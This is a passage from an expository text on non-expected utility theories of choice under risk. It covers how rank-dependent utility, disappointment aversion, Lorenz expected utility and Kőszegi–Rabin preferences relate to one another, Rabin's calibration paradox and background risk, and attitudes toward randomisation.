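A reference point can change from lottery to lottery without causing problems if it depends only on the lottery itself, as in Gul's model. Difficulties arise when something else moves it, such as the wording or the other options on offer. Prospect theory needs some account of where the reference point lies, and most versions simply assume a location. Schmidt and Zank (2010), in *Endogenizing Prospect Theory's Reference Point*, instead derive a unique reference point from conditions on preferences. The point can then be inferred from choices, but a new description can still change the preferences themselves.

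The theory can also depart from probabilistic sophistication when no probabilities are given. In its general form it attaches weights W⁺(E) and W⁻(E) directly to events. The weights need only be 0 for an impossible event, 1 for a certain one, and at least as high for an event as for any event it includes. Someone can therefore give red a weight of 0.3 and black 0.2, but "black or yellow" 0.6 and "red or yellow" 0.5, and so choose bets 1 and 4 from Ellsberg's urn. Tversky and Kahneman regard this freedom as an advantage, citing experiments in which people preferred bets on events in their own field of expertise to bets on chance events they considered equally likely.

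A person is probabilistically sophisticated only if both sets of weights depend on the same probability p, so that W⁺(E) = w⁺(p(E)) and W⁻(E) = w⁻(p(E)). Someone whose two sets of weights depend on different probabilities might rather win $100 if the home team wins than if the away team wins, and also rather lose $100 if the home team wins than if the away team wins. The first preference implies that they consider a home win more likely than an away win, and the second implies that they consider it less likely.

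## How the models overlap

Every model so far reduces to expected utility for some choice of its functions or parameters, such as β = 0 or w(p) = p. Some are also special cases of others. The table below extends a diagram in Masatlioglu and Raymond's *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence* (2014) and includes three models not yet introduced. Quadratic utility scores every pair of outcomes and averages the scores, weighting each by the product of the two outcomes' probabilities. Machina's quadratic example has this form. Lorenz expected utility multiplies expected utility by a discount for inequality among the possible utilities. The Kőszegi–Rabin model compares each outcome with everything else the lottery might have paid.

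| General model | Special case | When |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth preferences | Weighted utility, quadratic utility | Their functions are smooth |
| Betweenness | Weighted utility, disappointment aversion | Always |
| Cautious expected utility | Disappointment aversion | β is at least 0 |
| Rank-dependent utility | Dual theory | Utility equals money |
| Cumulative prospect theory | Rank-dependent utility | w⁻(p) = 1 − w⁺(1 − p) |
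| Lorenz expected utility | Rank-dependent utility, disappointment aversion | Always |
| Quadratic utility | Kőszegi–Rabin | Gains and losses count in proportion to their size |
| Rank-dependent utility | Kőszegi–Rabin | The same, and the person respects dominance |

### Betweenness and rank-dependent weights

Chew and Epstein pointed out in 1989 that a rank-dependent preference that satisfies betweenness must be expected utility. If w is smooth, the indifference curves in the probability triangle show why. Under rank-dependent utility, their slope is the expected utility slope multiplied by w′(1 − p_1)/w′(p_3). Betweenness makes the curves straight, so this ratio must be constant along each curve.

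Suppose the middle prize can be either $40 or $50, with the same starting probabilities of nothing, the middle prize and $100. The ratio w′(1 − p_1)/w′(p_3) is then the same in both cases, but the line for $50 is steeper because the middle utility is higher. After p_1 rises by the same small amount along both lines, the ratio and its numerator are still the same on both, so w′(p_3) must be too. But p_3 is higher on the steeper line, so w′ has the same value at two different probabilities. Other middle prizes lead to other values of p_3, so w′ is constant over a range of probabilities. The argument works from any starting point, so w is a straight line and w(p) = p.

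*Black-Box Strategies and Equilibrium for Games with Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Players* (Phade and Anantharam, 2020) proves the matching theorem for cumulative prospect theory, assuming only that the weighting functions w⁺ and w⁻ are continuous and increasing. If a person's preferences satisfy betweenness, both functions must be linear, so the person maximises the expected value of v. This person can still be loss averse, because a kink in v at a fixed reference point is compatible with independence.

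One of their examples describes a person with a linear value function and Prelec's one-parameter weighting function, with a = 0.5. This person values two coin flips at about $200 each: one between $460 and nothing, and one between $330 and $100. Under betweenness, an even mixture of the two flips would also be worth about $200, but the person values it at about $199.

### Two outcomes and three

Gul's disappointment aversion model satisfies betweenness, so the only preferences it shares with the rank-dependent model are expected utility preferences. The two models can still agree on every lottery with two outcomes. If the better outcome has probability p, Gul's model gives it the weight p / [1 + β(1 − p)]. A rank-dependent person with the same u and with w(p) equal to this weight has the same certainty equivalents for these lotteries.

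Rank-dependent utility and disappointment aversion assign different weights when a lottery has a third outcome. Suppose utility equals money, β = 1, and a lottery pays $90, a middle prize or nothing, with equal chances. The rank-dependent weights on the best, middle and worst outcomes are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, whatever the middle prize is. The disappointment-averse weights are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 if the middle prize disappoints, and 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 if it elates.

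| Middle prize | Disappointment aversion | Rank-dependent utility |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $18.00 | $18.00 |
| $15 | $24.00 | $22.50 |
| $30 | $30.00 | $27.00 |
| $60 | $37.50 | $36.00 |
| $90 | $45.00 | $45.00 |

The two models agree in the top and bottom rows, where the lottery has only two distinct outcomes. When the middle prize is $30, the disappointment-averse person prefers the lottery to a sure $28, but the rank-dependent person prefers the $28.

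A formula from Gul and Pesendorfer explains the gap. When β is positive, disappointment aversion gives a lottery the lowest value it has under any of a set of rank-dependent formulas. Each formula's weighting function has a kink at some probability z, and is 1 + β times as steep above z as below it. At any probability p, the lowest of these functions is the one with its kink at p, and its height there is p / [1 + β(1 − p)]. The rank-dependent person uses this lowest height at every probability, but the disappointment-averse person has to use one function for the whole lottery, so they never value it less than the rank-dependent person does. With two outcomes, only one probability matters, so the two people value the lottery equally.

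### Lorenz expected utility

Gul and Pesendorfer set out to describe every model in which shifting or rescaling all the utilities together never changes a preference, as in rank-dependent utility and disappointment aversion. The axiom behind this property, preference-mixture certainty independence, is stated only in terms of choices. It involves replacing the prizes in lotteries. Given a sure sum, such as $50, each prize above $50 becomes the certainty equivalent of a gamble that pays that prize with probability a and $50 otherwise. Each prize below $50 is replaced in the same way, but with probability b. The axiom requires that for every a there is some b, the same for all lotteries and all sure sums, such that these replacements never reverse a preference. The two probabilities can differ because $50 is the worse outcome in the first kind of gamble and the better outcome in the second.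 For a disappointment-averse person with β = 1, an a of 50% goes with a b of 20%. Each original prize then keeps a weight of one third, so all the utilities move two thirds of the way towards the utility of $50.

Preferences that satisfy the axiom, along with dominance, continuity and a ranking without cycles, have the form

V = δ(L) × expected utility,

where the worst possible sum has a utility of zero. L is the Lorenz curve, which economists use to describe inequality of income. Here L(s) is the share of expected utility that comes from the worst fraction s of the lottery's outcomes. The discount δ is 1 for a sure sum.

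In the lottery with equal chances of $90, $30 and nothing, the worst third contributes nothing and the worst two thirds contribute a quarter. For disappointment aversion, δ is the smallest value, over all s, of

[1 + βL(s)] / [1 + βs].

With β = 1, this is 0.75, at both one third and two thirds. The mean is $40, so the lottery is worth $30, as in the table. The rank-dependent person values it at $27, so their δ is 0.675. When β = 0, the formula gives δ = 1 for every lottery, which is expected utility. (One sentence of the 2023 draft gives β = 1 for this case, which is a slip.)

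Further axioms pick out particular models. These axioms concern mixtures of two lotteries, formed by replacing the two prizes at each percentile with a certainty equivalent, as before.

- If mixing two lotteries with any third one in this way never reverses a preference, the model is rank-dependent utility. In that case δ is linear, so the average of two Lorenz curves gets the average of their discounts.
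- A weaker axiom, hedging, requires only that a mixture of two lotteries be at least as good as the worse of them. It leads to the lowest value over a set of weighting functions.
- Betweenness leads to a model that Gul and Pesendorfer attribute to Klaus Nehring. In two-outcome lotteries it gives the better outcome a weight of p^σ / [p^σ + (1 + β)(1 − p)^σ].
- Hedging and betweenness together lead to disappointment aversion with β at or above zero.

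Nehring's weights follow Goldstein and Einhorn's formula in different notation, so they have the inverse-S shape when σ is below 1. Dean and Ortoleva, in *Allais, Ellsberg, and Preferences for Hedging*, use a stronger hedging axiom, which covers every way the payoffs of two lotteries could be correlated. Under this axiom, a lottery's value is the lowest that any function in a set of convex weighting functions gives it. Gul and Pesendorfer's kinked functions are convex when β is positive, so Dean and Ortoleva's model includes disappointment aversion as well as rank-dependent utility with a convex w.

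The discount δ captures the part of risk aversion that expected utility leaves out. Over a narrow enough range of payoffs, an expected utility maximiser with a smooth u is almost risk neutral. Any remaining risk aversion comes from δ, and Gul and Pesendorfer show that choices within a narrow range determine δ for all lotteries. If u is concave, the person is risk averse exactly when δ never falls as the utilities become more equal. Gul and Pesendorfer could not establish whether risk aversion always requires a concave u, as it does under rank-dependent utility and disappointment aversion.

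In *Rank Dependent Disappointment Aversion*, a later version of this work, Pesendorfer adds a model that combines a weighting function w, a parameter β ≥ 0 and a utility function. The model reduces to rank-dependent utility when β = 0 and to disappointment aversion when w(p) = p.

### Loss aversion as probability weighting

In 2006 and 2007, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin proposed a theory in which people compare outcomes with what they expected. In one version, which applies when people choose long before they learn the outcome, the reference point is the chosen lottery. If the lottery could pay nothing, $50 or $100, a person who wins $50 feels a gain relative to nothing and a loss relative to $100, and losses count λ times as much as gains.

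In a comparison of two outcomes, the better one is a gain relative to the worse one, and the worse one is a loss of the same size relative to the better one. Together they change the lottery's value by −(λ − 1) times the difference in utility, multiplied by both probabilities. The total is

V = expected utility − (λ − 1) × [sum over all pairs of p_i p_j |u_i − u_j|].

This is quadratic in the probabilities. It is also rank-dependent utility, with the same u and

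w(p) = (2 − λ)p + (λ − 1)p².

For example, if utility equals money and λ = 1.5, a coin flip between $100 and nothing is worth $50 − 0.5 × $25 = $37.50, and w(50%) is 0.375. The model also has a simple Lorenz form. The sum over pairs equals expected utility times G, the Gini coefficient of the utilities, so δ = 1 − (λ − 1)G.

When λ is above 2, w falls at first as p rises, so the person violates dominance. With λ = 3, a 10% chance of $100 is worth −$8, so the person would pay to avoid a free lottery ticket. Many applications use a λ of 2 or more, but Masatlioglu and Raymond note that most estimates of λ come from other models and may not carry over to this one.

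Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016) prove that rank-dependent utility and quadratic utility overlap in exactly this model, restricted to the values of λ that respect dominance. We therefore cannot tell from a person's choices among lotteries whether they dislike losses relative to their expectations or give more weight to bad outcomes, even if we know their utility function. Kőszegi and Rabin's model and Gul's both describe disappointment relative to expectations, but they overlap only in expected utility. This follows from the theorem on betweenness, since Gul's model satisfies betweenness and Kőszegi and Rabin's is rank-dependent.

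### A reversal that many models exclude

*Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Honda and Sun, 2024) describes a pattern of choice that differs from Allais's. A person compares two lotteries, each with a 90% chance of nothing. The riskier one also has a 5% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $200, and the safer one has a 10% chance of $150. The person chooses the riskier lottery, perhaps because they will probably win nothing anyway. But when the 90% chance of nothing becomes a 90% chance of $90 in both lotteries, they prefer the safer one.

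Rank-dependent utility rules this out for every u and w. The worst outcome has the same probability in both lotteries, so it has the same decision weight and cancels out when they are compared. Raising it to $90 does not change the ranks or the other weights. The same argument applies to cumulative prospect theory, as long as the reference point stays the same.

Disappointment aversion and cautious expected utility rule out the reversal only under further conditions. The riskier lottery is a mean-preserving spread of the safer one, so a risk-averse person takes the safer lottery both times. Under disappointment aversion, everyone with a concave u and a β of at least zero is risk-averse. Other utility functions can produce the reversal, for example when β = 1 and the utilities of $0, $90, $100, $150 and $200 are 0, 0.99, 1, 1.495 and 2. The riskier lottery is then slightly better when the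 worst outcome is $0 (0.0789 against 0.0787) and slightly worse when it is $90 (1.0164 against 1.0166), because $100 now counts as a disappointment. These preferences also fit cautious expected utility, since β is positive. But the example needs a utility function that is almost flat between $90 and $100 and much steeper above $100.

Machina's smooth preferences allow the reversal more easily. Replacing the $0 outcome with $90 improves both lotteries, and under Hypothesis II a better lottery has a more concave local utility function. Someone can therefore like having $150 spread into $100 and $200 when the other outcome is $0, but dislike it when the other outcome is $90. Honda and Sun propose a model in which the utility function depends on the chance of getting no more than a fixed, disappointing sum.

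They also ran an experiment in which the worst outcome rose in ten steps from nothing to about $4. Participants could switch between the riskier and the safer lottery at most once, and 120 of 217 did. Any such switch contradicts rank-dependent utility. Only 57 switched from the riskier lottery to the safer one, as in the example, while 63 switched the other way. The two lotteries always had the same mean, so people close to risk neutral had little reason to prefer either, and some of the switching may be noise.

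## Small gambles, large gambles and background risk

Under expected utility with a smooth utility function, people are nearly neutral toward risk when the stakes are small. Under rank-dependent utility, disappointment aversion and cumulative prospect theory, they can remain cautious however small the stakes are.

### Two orders of risk aversion

Suppose someone faces an even chance of winning or losing t dollars. The mean is zero, so the risk premium is the most they would pay to avoid the bet. Segal and Spivak (1990), in *First order versus second order risk aversion*, classify preferences by how fast this premium falls as t shrinks. When t is small, the premium is proportional to t under first-order risk aversion, so halving the bet halves the premium. Under second-order risk aversion it is proportional to t², so halving the bet cuts the premium to a quarter.

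An expected utility maximiser with logarithmic utility and wealth W is indifferent between the bet and a sure wealth of √((W + t)(W − t)). The premium is therefore W − √(W² − t²), or about t²/2W. For other smooth utility functions it is about t²/2 times the Arrow–Pratt ratio.

Under rank-dependent utility with linear utility, the win has a weight of w(½) and the loss a weight of 1 − w(½). The premium is

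[1 − 2w(½)] × t.

In Gul's model with linear utility, the win has a weight of 1/(2 + β), so the premium is βt/(2 + β). In cumulative prospect theory, we look for the sure loss that is as bad as the bet. With an exponent of 0.88 for gains and losses, this loss is

[w⁻(½) − w⁺(½)/λ]^(1/0.88) × t.

| Model | Premium | t = $10 | t = $100 | t = $1,000 | t = $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, logarithmic, wealth of $100,000 | About t²/2W | $0.0005 | $0.05 | $5 | $13,400 |
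| Rank-dependent utility, linear, g = 0.61 | 0.159t | $1.59 | $15.90 | $159 | $7,900 |
| Disappointment aversion, linear, β = 1 | 0.333t | $3.33 | $33.30 | $333 | $16,700 |
| Cumulative prospect theory, 1992 estimates | 0.223t | $2.23 | $22.30 | $223 | $11,200 |

For a $100 bet, the rank-dependent premium is more than 300 times the expected utility premium. But the expected utility premium grows faster as the bet gets larger, and it is the larger of the two for bets above about $31,000.

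Like expected utility, Machina's smooth preferences give second-order risk aversion. Around a sure sum, a person with such preferences judges small bets by a local utility function that is almost straight over a short range, so the win and the loss nearly cancel and only the effect of curvature remains. For the mean-variance investor, the premium for a bet of t dollars is exactly γt²/2. If γ is 0.01, this is $50 for a $100 bet but half a cent for a $1 bet, so second-order risk aversion can still be strong at moderate stakes. Betweenness preferences can be of either order. Weighted utility with smooth functions is second-order, while disappointment aversion with a positive β is first-order.

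An expected utility maximiser can be first-order risk averse at isolated sums where utility has a kink. Machina gives the example of income tax, which creates a kink in the utility of pre-tax income at the edge of each tax bracket. Under rank-dependent utility, a pessimistic person is first-order risk averse at any level of wealth, because there is a kink at every sure sum.

### Full insurance at an unfair price

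The order of risk aversion affects how much insurance people buy. Suppose someone has a 1% chance of losing $10,000, and an insurer charges 1.05 cents per dollar of cover, 5% more than it expects to pay out. A fully insured person who gives up the last dollar of cover saves 1.05 cents and takes on a 1% chance of losing $1, which costs 1 cent on average. Under second-order risk aversion, the risk premium on such a small risk is negligible, so they give up that dollar of cover. The person with logarithmic utility and $100,000 insures only about $5,200 of the possible loss.

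Under first-order risk aversion, the choice of how much cover to keep depends on the decision weight of the loss. A 1% chance of loss has a weight of 1.98% in Gul's model with β = 1, and 8.8% in the rank-dependent model with g = 0.61. A person therefore keeps full cover as long as a dollar of it costs less than 1.98 cents in Gul's model, or less than 8.8 cents in the rank-dependent model.

Cumulative prospect theory can lead to all-or-nothing insurance choices. If people count the price of insurance as a loss, both possible outcomes are losses. The value function is convex for losses, so either full cover or no cover is always at least as good as partial cover. With the 1992 estimates, people buy full cover at prices up to about 2.6 cents per dollar of cover and none at higher prices.

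### Rabin's calibration theorem

In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin showed that expected utility cannot explain caution about small bets without implying absurd caution about large ones. Suppose an expected utility maximiser with concave utility would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at every level of wealth. They must then also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large.

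To see why, let r be the utility that the person would lose by losing $100 now. Since they refuse the bet, gaining $110 adds at most r. Now suppose they are $110 richer. Because utility is concave, the last $100 of that gain provided at most 10/11 of its utility, so losing $100 would now cost at most 10/11 of r. They still refuse the bet, so a second gain of $110 adds at most 10/11 of r. Each further $110 lowers the limit by the same factor, so an unlimited gain adds at most

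r × [1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …] = 11r.

Losses become more costly as they accumulate. The first $200 costs at least 2r, because the second $100 hurts at least as much as the first. At this lower wealth, the person still refuses the bet, so losing another $100 must cost at least as much as gaining $110 would add. That $110 is worth at least 1.1r, because each dollar matters at least as much as it did in the first $100 lost. The second $200 therefore costs at least 2.2r, the third at least 2.42r, and so on. Losing $1,000 costs at least

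2r × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) = 12.2r,

which is more than any gain can add.

The premise implies that marginal utility falls implausibly fast, by at least one eleventh for every $210 of added wealth. If the person became $20,000 richer, an extra dollar would be worth less than one eight-thousandth of what it is worth now. This doesn't apply to the person with logarithmic utility and $100,000, who accepts the small bet because its mean gain of $5 far exceeds the risk premium of about 5 cents.

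Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Roberto Serrano defended expected utility by arguing that no reasonable person would refuse the small bet over such a wide range of wealth. Safra and Segal (2006) reply in *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* that a much narrower range is enough. If someone refuses the bet at their present wealth and at every level up to $20,000 higher, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $3,450 or gaining $10 million. If they refuse it at their present wealth and at every level down to $30,000 lower, they must also refuse a gamble that has a 1 in 1,700 chance of losing $30,000 and otherwise gains $1 million.

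### Which models escape when the bet stands alone

Under rank-dependent utility with linear utility, a person refuses a coin flip that loses $100 or gains $110 if w(½) is below 10/21, or about 0.476. With g = 0.61, w(½) is 0.421, so they refuse. But they will risk losing $1,000 on a coin flip if they can gain more than $1,377. Safra and Segal show that disappointment aversion with linear utility and β = 1 also avoids the paradox. This person requires a gain of twice the possible loss at any stakes, or $2,000 for a possible loss of $1,000. With the 1992 estimates of cumulative prospect theory, the required gain is about $2,740.

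These models avoid Rabin's conclusion because the required gain grows in proportion to the possible loss, but many second-order models do not avoid it. Safra and Segal extend Rabin's argument to betweenness preferences under Machina's Hypothesis II, which requires local utility functions to be at least as concave at better lotteries as at worse ones. If someone refuses the small bet at every wealth level in a range, an expected utility maximiser with the local utility function at any of those levels would also refuse it at that level. By Hypothesis II, the function at the top of the range is at least as concave as the others, so an expected utility maximiser with that function would refuse the bet throughout the range, and Rabin's argument applies. Under betweenness, the same function determines which lotteries are worse than having the top wealth level for certain, so the person refuses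 the same large gambles as this expected utility maximiser.

The argument also works under Hypothesis I, which requires that the Arrow–Pratt ratio of each local utility function never rise with x, and under the opposite of either hypothesis. For smooth preferences without betweenness, Safra and Segal use Hypothesis II and a stronger premise. In their example, someone has a 0.2% chance of ending up $40,000 below their present wealth and a 99.8% chance of ending up at some level in the $40,000 range. Whatever that level is, they refuse to add the small bet to it. They must then refuse a gamble with a 0.2% chance of losing $40,000 and a 99.8% chance of gaining about $340 million.

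### Why background risk matters

Someone offered a small bet usually faces other risks already, such as uncertainty about the value of their house or next year's income. If they evaluate the bet together with these risks, first-order risk aversion can largely disappear.

Suppose a person with linear utility and β = 1 faces an even chance of gaining or losing $10,000. Under disappointment aversion, this risk is worth −$3,333.33. Adding an independent coin flip that gains $110 or loses $100 produces equal chances of $10,110, $9,900, −$9,890 and −$10,100, of which only the last two are disappointing. The combined lottery is worth −$3,328.33, so the coin flip adds $5, exactly its mean. On its own, the coin flip is worth −$30. The large risk determines whether the combined outcome is elating or disappointing, so winning and losing the small bet have equal weight.

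Rank-dependent utility behaves similarly when the background risk takes many values. With linear utility and w(p) = p², the coin flip alone is worth −$47.50. If the person's other wealth is equally likely to be anywhere in a $10,000 range, adding the coin flip is worth about $3.90. This is because winning or losing $100 moves total wealth only slightly up or down the ranking of possible outcomes, and outcomes with similar ranks have nearly equal weights. As the range widens, the value of the coin flip approaches $5.

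If we try to preserve caution by requiring a person to refuse the small favourable bet whatever other risks they face, that person must also refuse extremely favourable large gambles. Safra and Segal (2008) show this in the published version of *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories*, which extends Rabin's conclusion to general non-expected utility theories. Their result covers every risk-averse preference with a Gateaux differentiable value function, as Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020) explain in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*.

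Disappointment aversion is not Gateaux differentiable, but in 2009 Safra and Segal proved a similar result for betweenness preferences without assuming differentiability. The lotteries that are as good as a given sure sum all share one utility function. In Gul's model, this function has a kink only at the sure sum. If background risk can move the person's wealth far from the kink, they will refuse the small bet only if the function is curved elsewhere too. If they refuse it under enough background risks, the function must be curved over a wide range, and Rabin's argument then applies.

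*Resolving Rabin's paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2020) reports Peter Wakker's objection that it is restrictive and implausible to assume someone would refuse the bet under every background risk. Nicholas Barberis, Ming Huang and Richard Thaler had already shown that this assumption rules out probability weighting by itself. A person with first-order risk aversion can accept the small bet when they face large background risks and refuse it otherwise, without making absurd choices about large gambles.

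### When accepting the bet dominates refusing it

Mu and colleagues need no assumption about large gambles. They prove that, with enough background risk, accepting a small favourable bet gives a distribution of final wealth that first-order stochastically dominates the one from rejecting it.

Accepting the coin flip can change whether a person reaches a given target for final wealth, such as $100,000. If they would otherwise fall up to $110 short, winning lets them reach it. If they would otherwise exceed it by less than $100, losing makes them miss it. Winning and losing are equally likely, but the range below the target is 10% wider. Accepting therefore improves the chance of reaching the target unless the probability density of wealth is at least about 10% higher just above the target than just below it. If accepting improves the chance for every target, it dominates refusing.

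The theorem uses one number for the bet and another for the background risk. The riskiness R of a bet X solves

E[exp(−X/R)] = 1.

For the coin flip, R is about $1,101. An expected utility maximiser whose Arrow–Pratt ratio is 1/R at every wealth is indifferent to the bet. At a wealth of $100,000, this ratio is about 91 times that of logarithmic utility. If a background risk has density g, its size S is one divided by the largest value of g′/g, the fastest proportional rate at which the density rises with wealth. By the theorem, if X has a positive mean and R is at most S, the distribution of final wealth with X dominates the distribution without it.

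The proof treats the background risk's cumulative distribution function G as if it were a utility function. Accepting dominates refusing if, for every sum a,

E[G(a − X)] ≤ G(a).

This inequality also describes an imaginary person with utility function G who refuses −X, the opposite side of the bet, at every wealth. Someone with the risk-loving utility function exp(a/S) refuses −X whenever R is at most S. The Arrow–Pratt ratio of G, −g′/g, is never below −1/S, the ratio for exp(a/S). The person with utility G is therefore at least as risk averse as the person with utility exp(a/S), and also refuses −X.

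Mu and colleagues calculate, for three distributions of background wealth, what standard deviation is enough for accepting a gamble to dominate rejecting it. For the normal distribution, they assume that mean wealth is $100,000 and that final wealth cannot fall below zero.

| Possible gain and loss | Laplace | Logistic | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $11 and $10 | $156 | $200 | $3,319 |
| $110 and $100 | $1,557 | $1,997 | $10,498 |
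| $550 and $500 | $7,785 | $9,984 | $23,526 |

By comparison, the value of $100,000 invested in an S&P 500 index fund has a standard deviation of about $1,000 after a day and $15,000 after a year. Less background risk is enough under some models. With the 1992 estimates of cumulative prospect theory, a person accepts the $110 bet once the standard deviation reaches a threshold between $434 and $612, depending on the distribution.

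The normal case needs a lower limit on wealth because the density of a normal distribution rises more and more steeply towards the far left. Without the limit, what happens far below zero could lead an expected utility maximiser with a constant Arrow–Pratt ratio to refuse the bet, however large the background risk was.

The theorem means that people with plausible background risks will not refuse small favourable bets if they respect dominance and take those risks into account. All probabilistically sophisticated preferences over final wealth respect dominance, so no choice of w, β or local utility function can explain such refusals if the background risk is large enough.

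### Giving up one of the conditions

Mu and colleagues favour the explanation that people judge each bet separately from their other risks, which economists call narrow framing. They cite a study of a US bank's clients, whose median wealth was above $10 million, in which 71% refused a hypothetical bet with an even chance of gaining $550 or losing $500. These clients presumably had far more background risk than the theorem requires.

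Narrow framing lets first-order models keep their premiums for small bets. But Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker showed in 2009 that people who judge simultaneous bets separately can choose a combination that another available combination dominates, unless their risk aversion stays constant as wealth changes. This can happen even if they respect dominance within each choice.

In *Calibration without reduction for non-expected utility*, Freeman (2015) instead lets people consider all their risks but evaluate them in stages. Suppose the small bet resolves first. For each result, the person replaces the remaining background risk with its certainty equivalent and then applies the model to the bet. If utility is linear, winning raises this certainty equivalent by $110 and losing lowers it by $100, so the decision is the same as without background risk. The rank-dependent person with w(p) = p² again values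 the bet at −$47.50 and refuses it.

Evaluating risks stage by stage fits some evidence on background risk better than combining them into one lottery. Laboratory, survey and portfolio data suggest that facing other risks makes people more cautious, as Freeman notes in *Risk Taking with Background Risk under Recursive Rank-Dependent Utility* (2016). But Quiggin proved in 2003 that an unfavourable background risk makes a rank-dependent person with linear utility less cautious if they combine all the risks into one lottery. Freeman shows that if a person with convex w and concave u evaluates the risks stage by stage, an unfavourable background risk makes them more cautious whenever it would do so under expected utility with the same u.

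The drawback is that value no longer depends only on the final probabilities. Two arrangements can give the same distribution of wealth but have different values because their risks resolve in different stages. A person's preferences over lotteries within a stage can still respect dominance, but they may refuse a bet that improves the distribution of their final wealth.

Defenders of expected utility can reply that people may not share the probabilities that economists attribute to them. *Calibrating the Subjective* (2024) finds that the absurd implications in Rabin's argument vanish when probabilities are subjective. Someone who refuses a bet that pays $110 if an event happens and loses $100 otherwise may think that the event has less than a 47.6% chance, so we cannot infer from the refusal that their utility is sharply curved. This reply is more convincing for bets on sports or share prices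 than for the flip of a coin that the person accepts is fair.

### Testing the premise

Most laboratory evidence does not test Rabin's premise directly. In *Small Stakes Risk Aversion in the Laboratory*, Harrison, Lau and colleagues (2017) point out that the premise concerns the same person's choices at different levels of wealth. Observing that many people refuse a bet, each at their own current wealth, is not enough to test it.

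Bleichrodt and colleagues summarise experiments by James Cox and others in 2013 that varied the sure sum offered as an alternative to a gamble. In Germany, 41 students chose between a sure sum and an even chance of €110 more or €100 less. Majorities chose the sure sum when it was €3,000, €9,000, €50,000, €70,000, €90,000 and €110,000. The researchers arranged with a casino to pay the large prizes with a small probability. In India, a majority of 30 students refused to risk losing 20 rupees to gain 30 when the sure sum ranged from 100 to 6,000 rupees, and a majority of 40 others refused to risk losing 50 rupees to gain 90 when it ranged from 50 to 5,000. For these students, 50 rupees was about a day's pay.

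Rank-dependent utility with a linear utility function can match these refusals if w(½) is at most 0.476 for the German students, 0.40 for the first Indian group and 0.357 for the second. The 1992 estimate of 0.421 is low enough only for the German students. A concave utility function would raise these limits somewhat.

Bleichrodt and colleagues studied 77 students in Rotterdam to separate probability weighting from loss aversion. Of these students, 88% refused an even chance of winning €11 or losing €10. The researchers then measured the chance of winning to which the rank-dependent model gives a weight of one half for each student, which averaged 63%. When they raised the chance of winning to this level, 74% still refused, although a rank-dependent person with linear utility would accept. When they measured the weights on gains and losses separately, the corrected chance averaged only 52%,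 and 87% of students refused at their own corrected chance. The students' utility was close to linear, and they counted losses about twice as heavily as gains.

The researchers also compared two descriptions of the same final sums. In one, students first received extra money and then chose whether to take a bet that could lose some of it. In the other, they chose between a sure €10 and roughly an even chance of €21. In the first case 78% chose the safe option, compared with 62% in the second. This difference contradicts any model in which only final wealth matters, and supports the view that people count gains and losses from a reference point. Bleichrodt and colleagues conclude that loss aversion alone explains Rabin's paradox, and that probability weighting explains the caution that remains when all outcomes are gains.

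The result may not extend far beyond students, since most respondents in Chapman and colleagues' surveys of the US public accepted a small bet with a negative expected value.

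## Randomisation and choices made in stages

Someone who finds two lotteries equally good could toss a coin to choose between them. An expected utility maximiser is indifferent to the toss, but some of the other models allow people to like or dislike it. The models also differ from expected utility when part of the risk resolves before a person chooses, because the person may then want to abandon their plan.

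### Tossing a coin between equally good lotteries

Betweenness implies indifference to the toss. Under rank-dependent utility, the answer depends on w. Recall that V is the utility of the worst outcome plus the steps up in utility from it, each multiplied by w of the chance of reaching that step. Let p be the chance of reaching some step under one lottery and q the chance under the other. If a fair coin decides between the lotteries, the chance of reaching the step is the average of p and q. For a convex w,

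w((p + q)/2) ≤ [w(p) + w(q)]/2.

The toss therefore gives each step at most the average of its weights under the two lotteries, so V for the toss is at most the average of their values. If w is strictly convex, the person dislikes a toss between any two different but equally good lotteries. A concave w reverses the inequality, so the person likes the toss.

Suppose utility equals money, and a person is indifferent between a sure sum and a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. If the person tosses another coin to choose between them, the result is a 25% chance of $100, a 50% chance of the sure sum and a 25% chance of nothing.

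| Weighting function | Value of the $100 flip | Value of the toss |
|---|---|---|
| w(p) = p² (convex) | $25 | $18.75 |
| w(p) = 2p − p² (concave) | $75 | $81.25 |

With an inverse-S function, the same person can like some mixtures and dislike others. Phade and Anantharam describe a woman with an exponent of 0.8 and Prelec's weighting function with a = 0.6. She values a 34% chance of $20,000 at about $5,400 and a 17% chance of $30,000 at about $5,150. But she values a mixture that gives her the second lottery one time in 17, and the first otherwise, at about $5,900, because she overweights the resulting 1% chance of $30,000.

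People with smooth preferences may also like or dislike the toss. Under cautious expected utility, people never dislike it. If two lotteries have the same certainty equivalent c, each is worth at least c under every utility function in the person's set, and so is any mixture of them.

### Diversification and games

Diversifying mixes the payoffs of bets, whereas tossing a coin to choose between them mixes their probabilities. The two bets from earlier each pay $30 or $10, on opposite sides of the same coin. Holding half of each bet pays $20 for certain, but tossing a second coin to decide which bet to take still gives equal chances of $30 and $10. The person with w(p) = p² values the two halves at $20 and the toss at $15, so they like to diversify even though they never like to randomise.

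In *Diversification Preferences in the Theory of Choice*, De Giorgi and Mahmoud (2016) report that a person who respects dominance is strongly risk averse exactly when they never object to splitting their money between two assets with the same distribution. Weak risk aversion is enough to guarantee this willingness to split under expected utility, but under rank-dependent utility, someone who is only weakly risk averse will sometimes prefer to put everything into one asset.

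A dislike of randomising causes a problem in game theory, because many games have a Nash equilibrium only if players randomise. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Suppose Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins $25 if both choose heads and $100 if both choose tails, while Bob wins a prize if their choices differ. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, because one player would always gain by switching.

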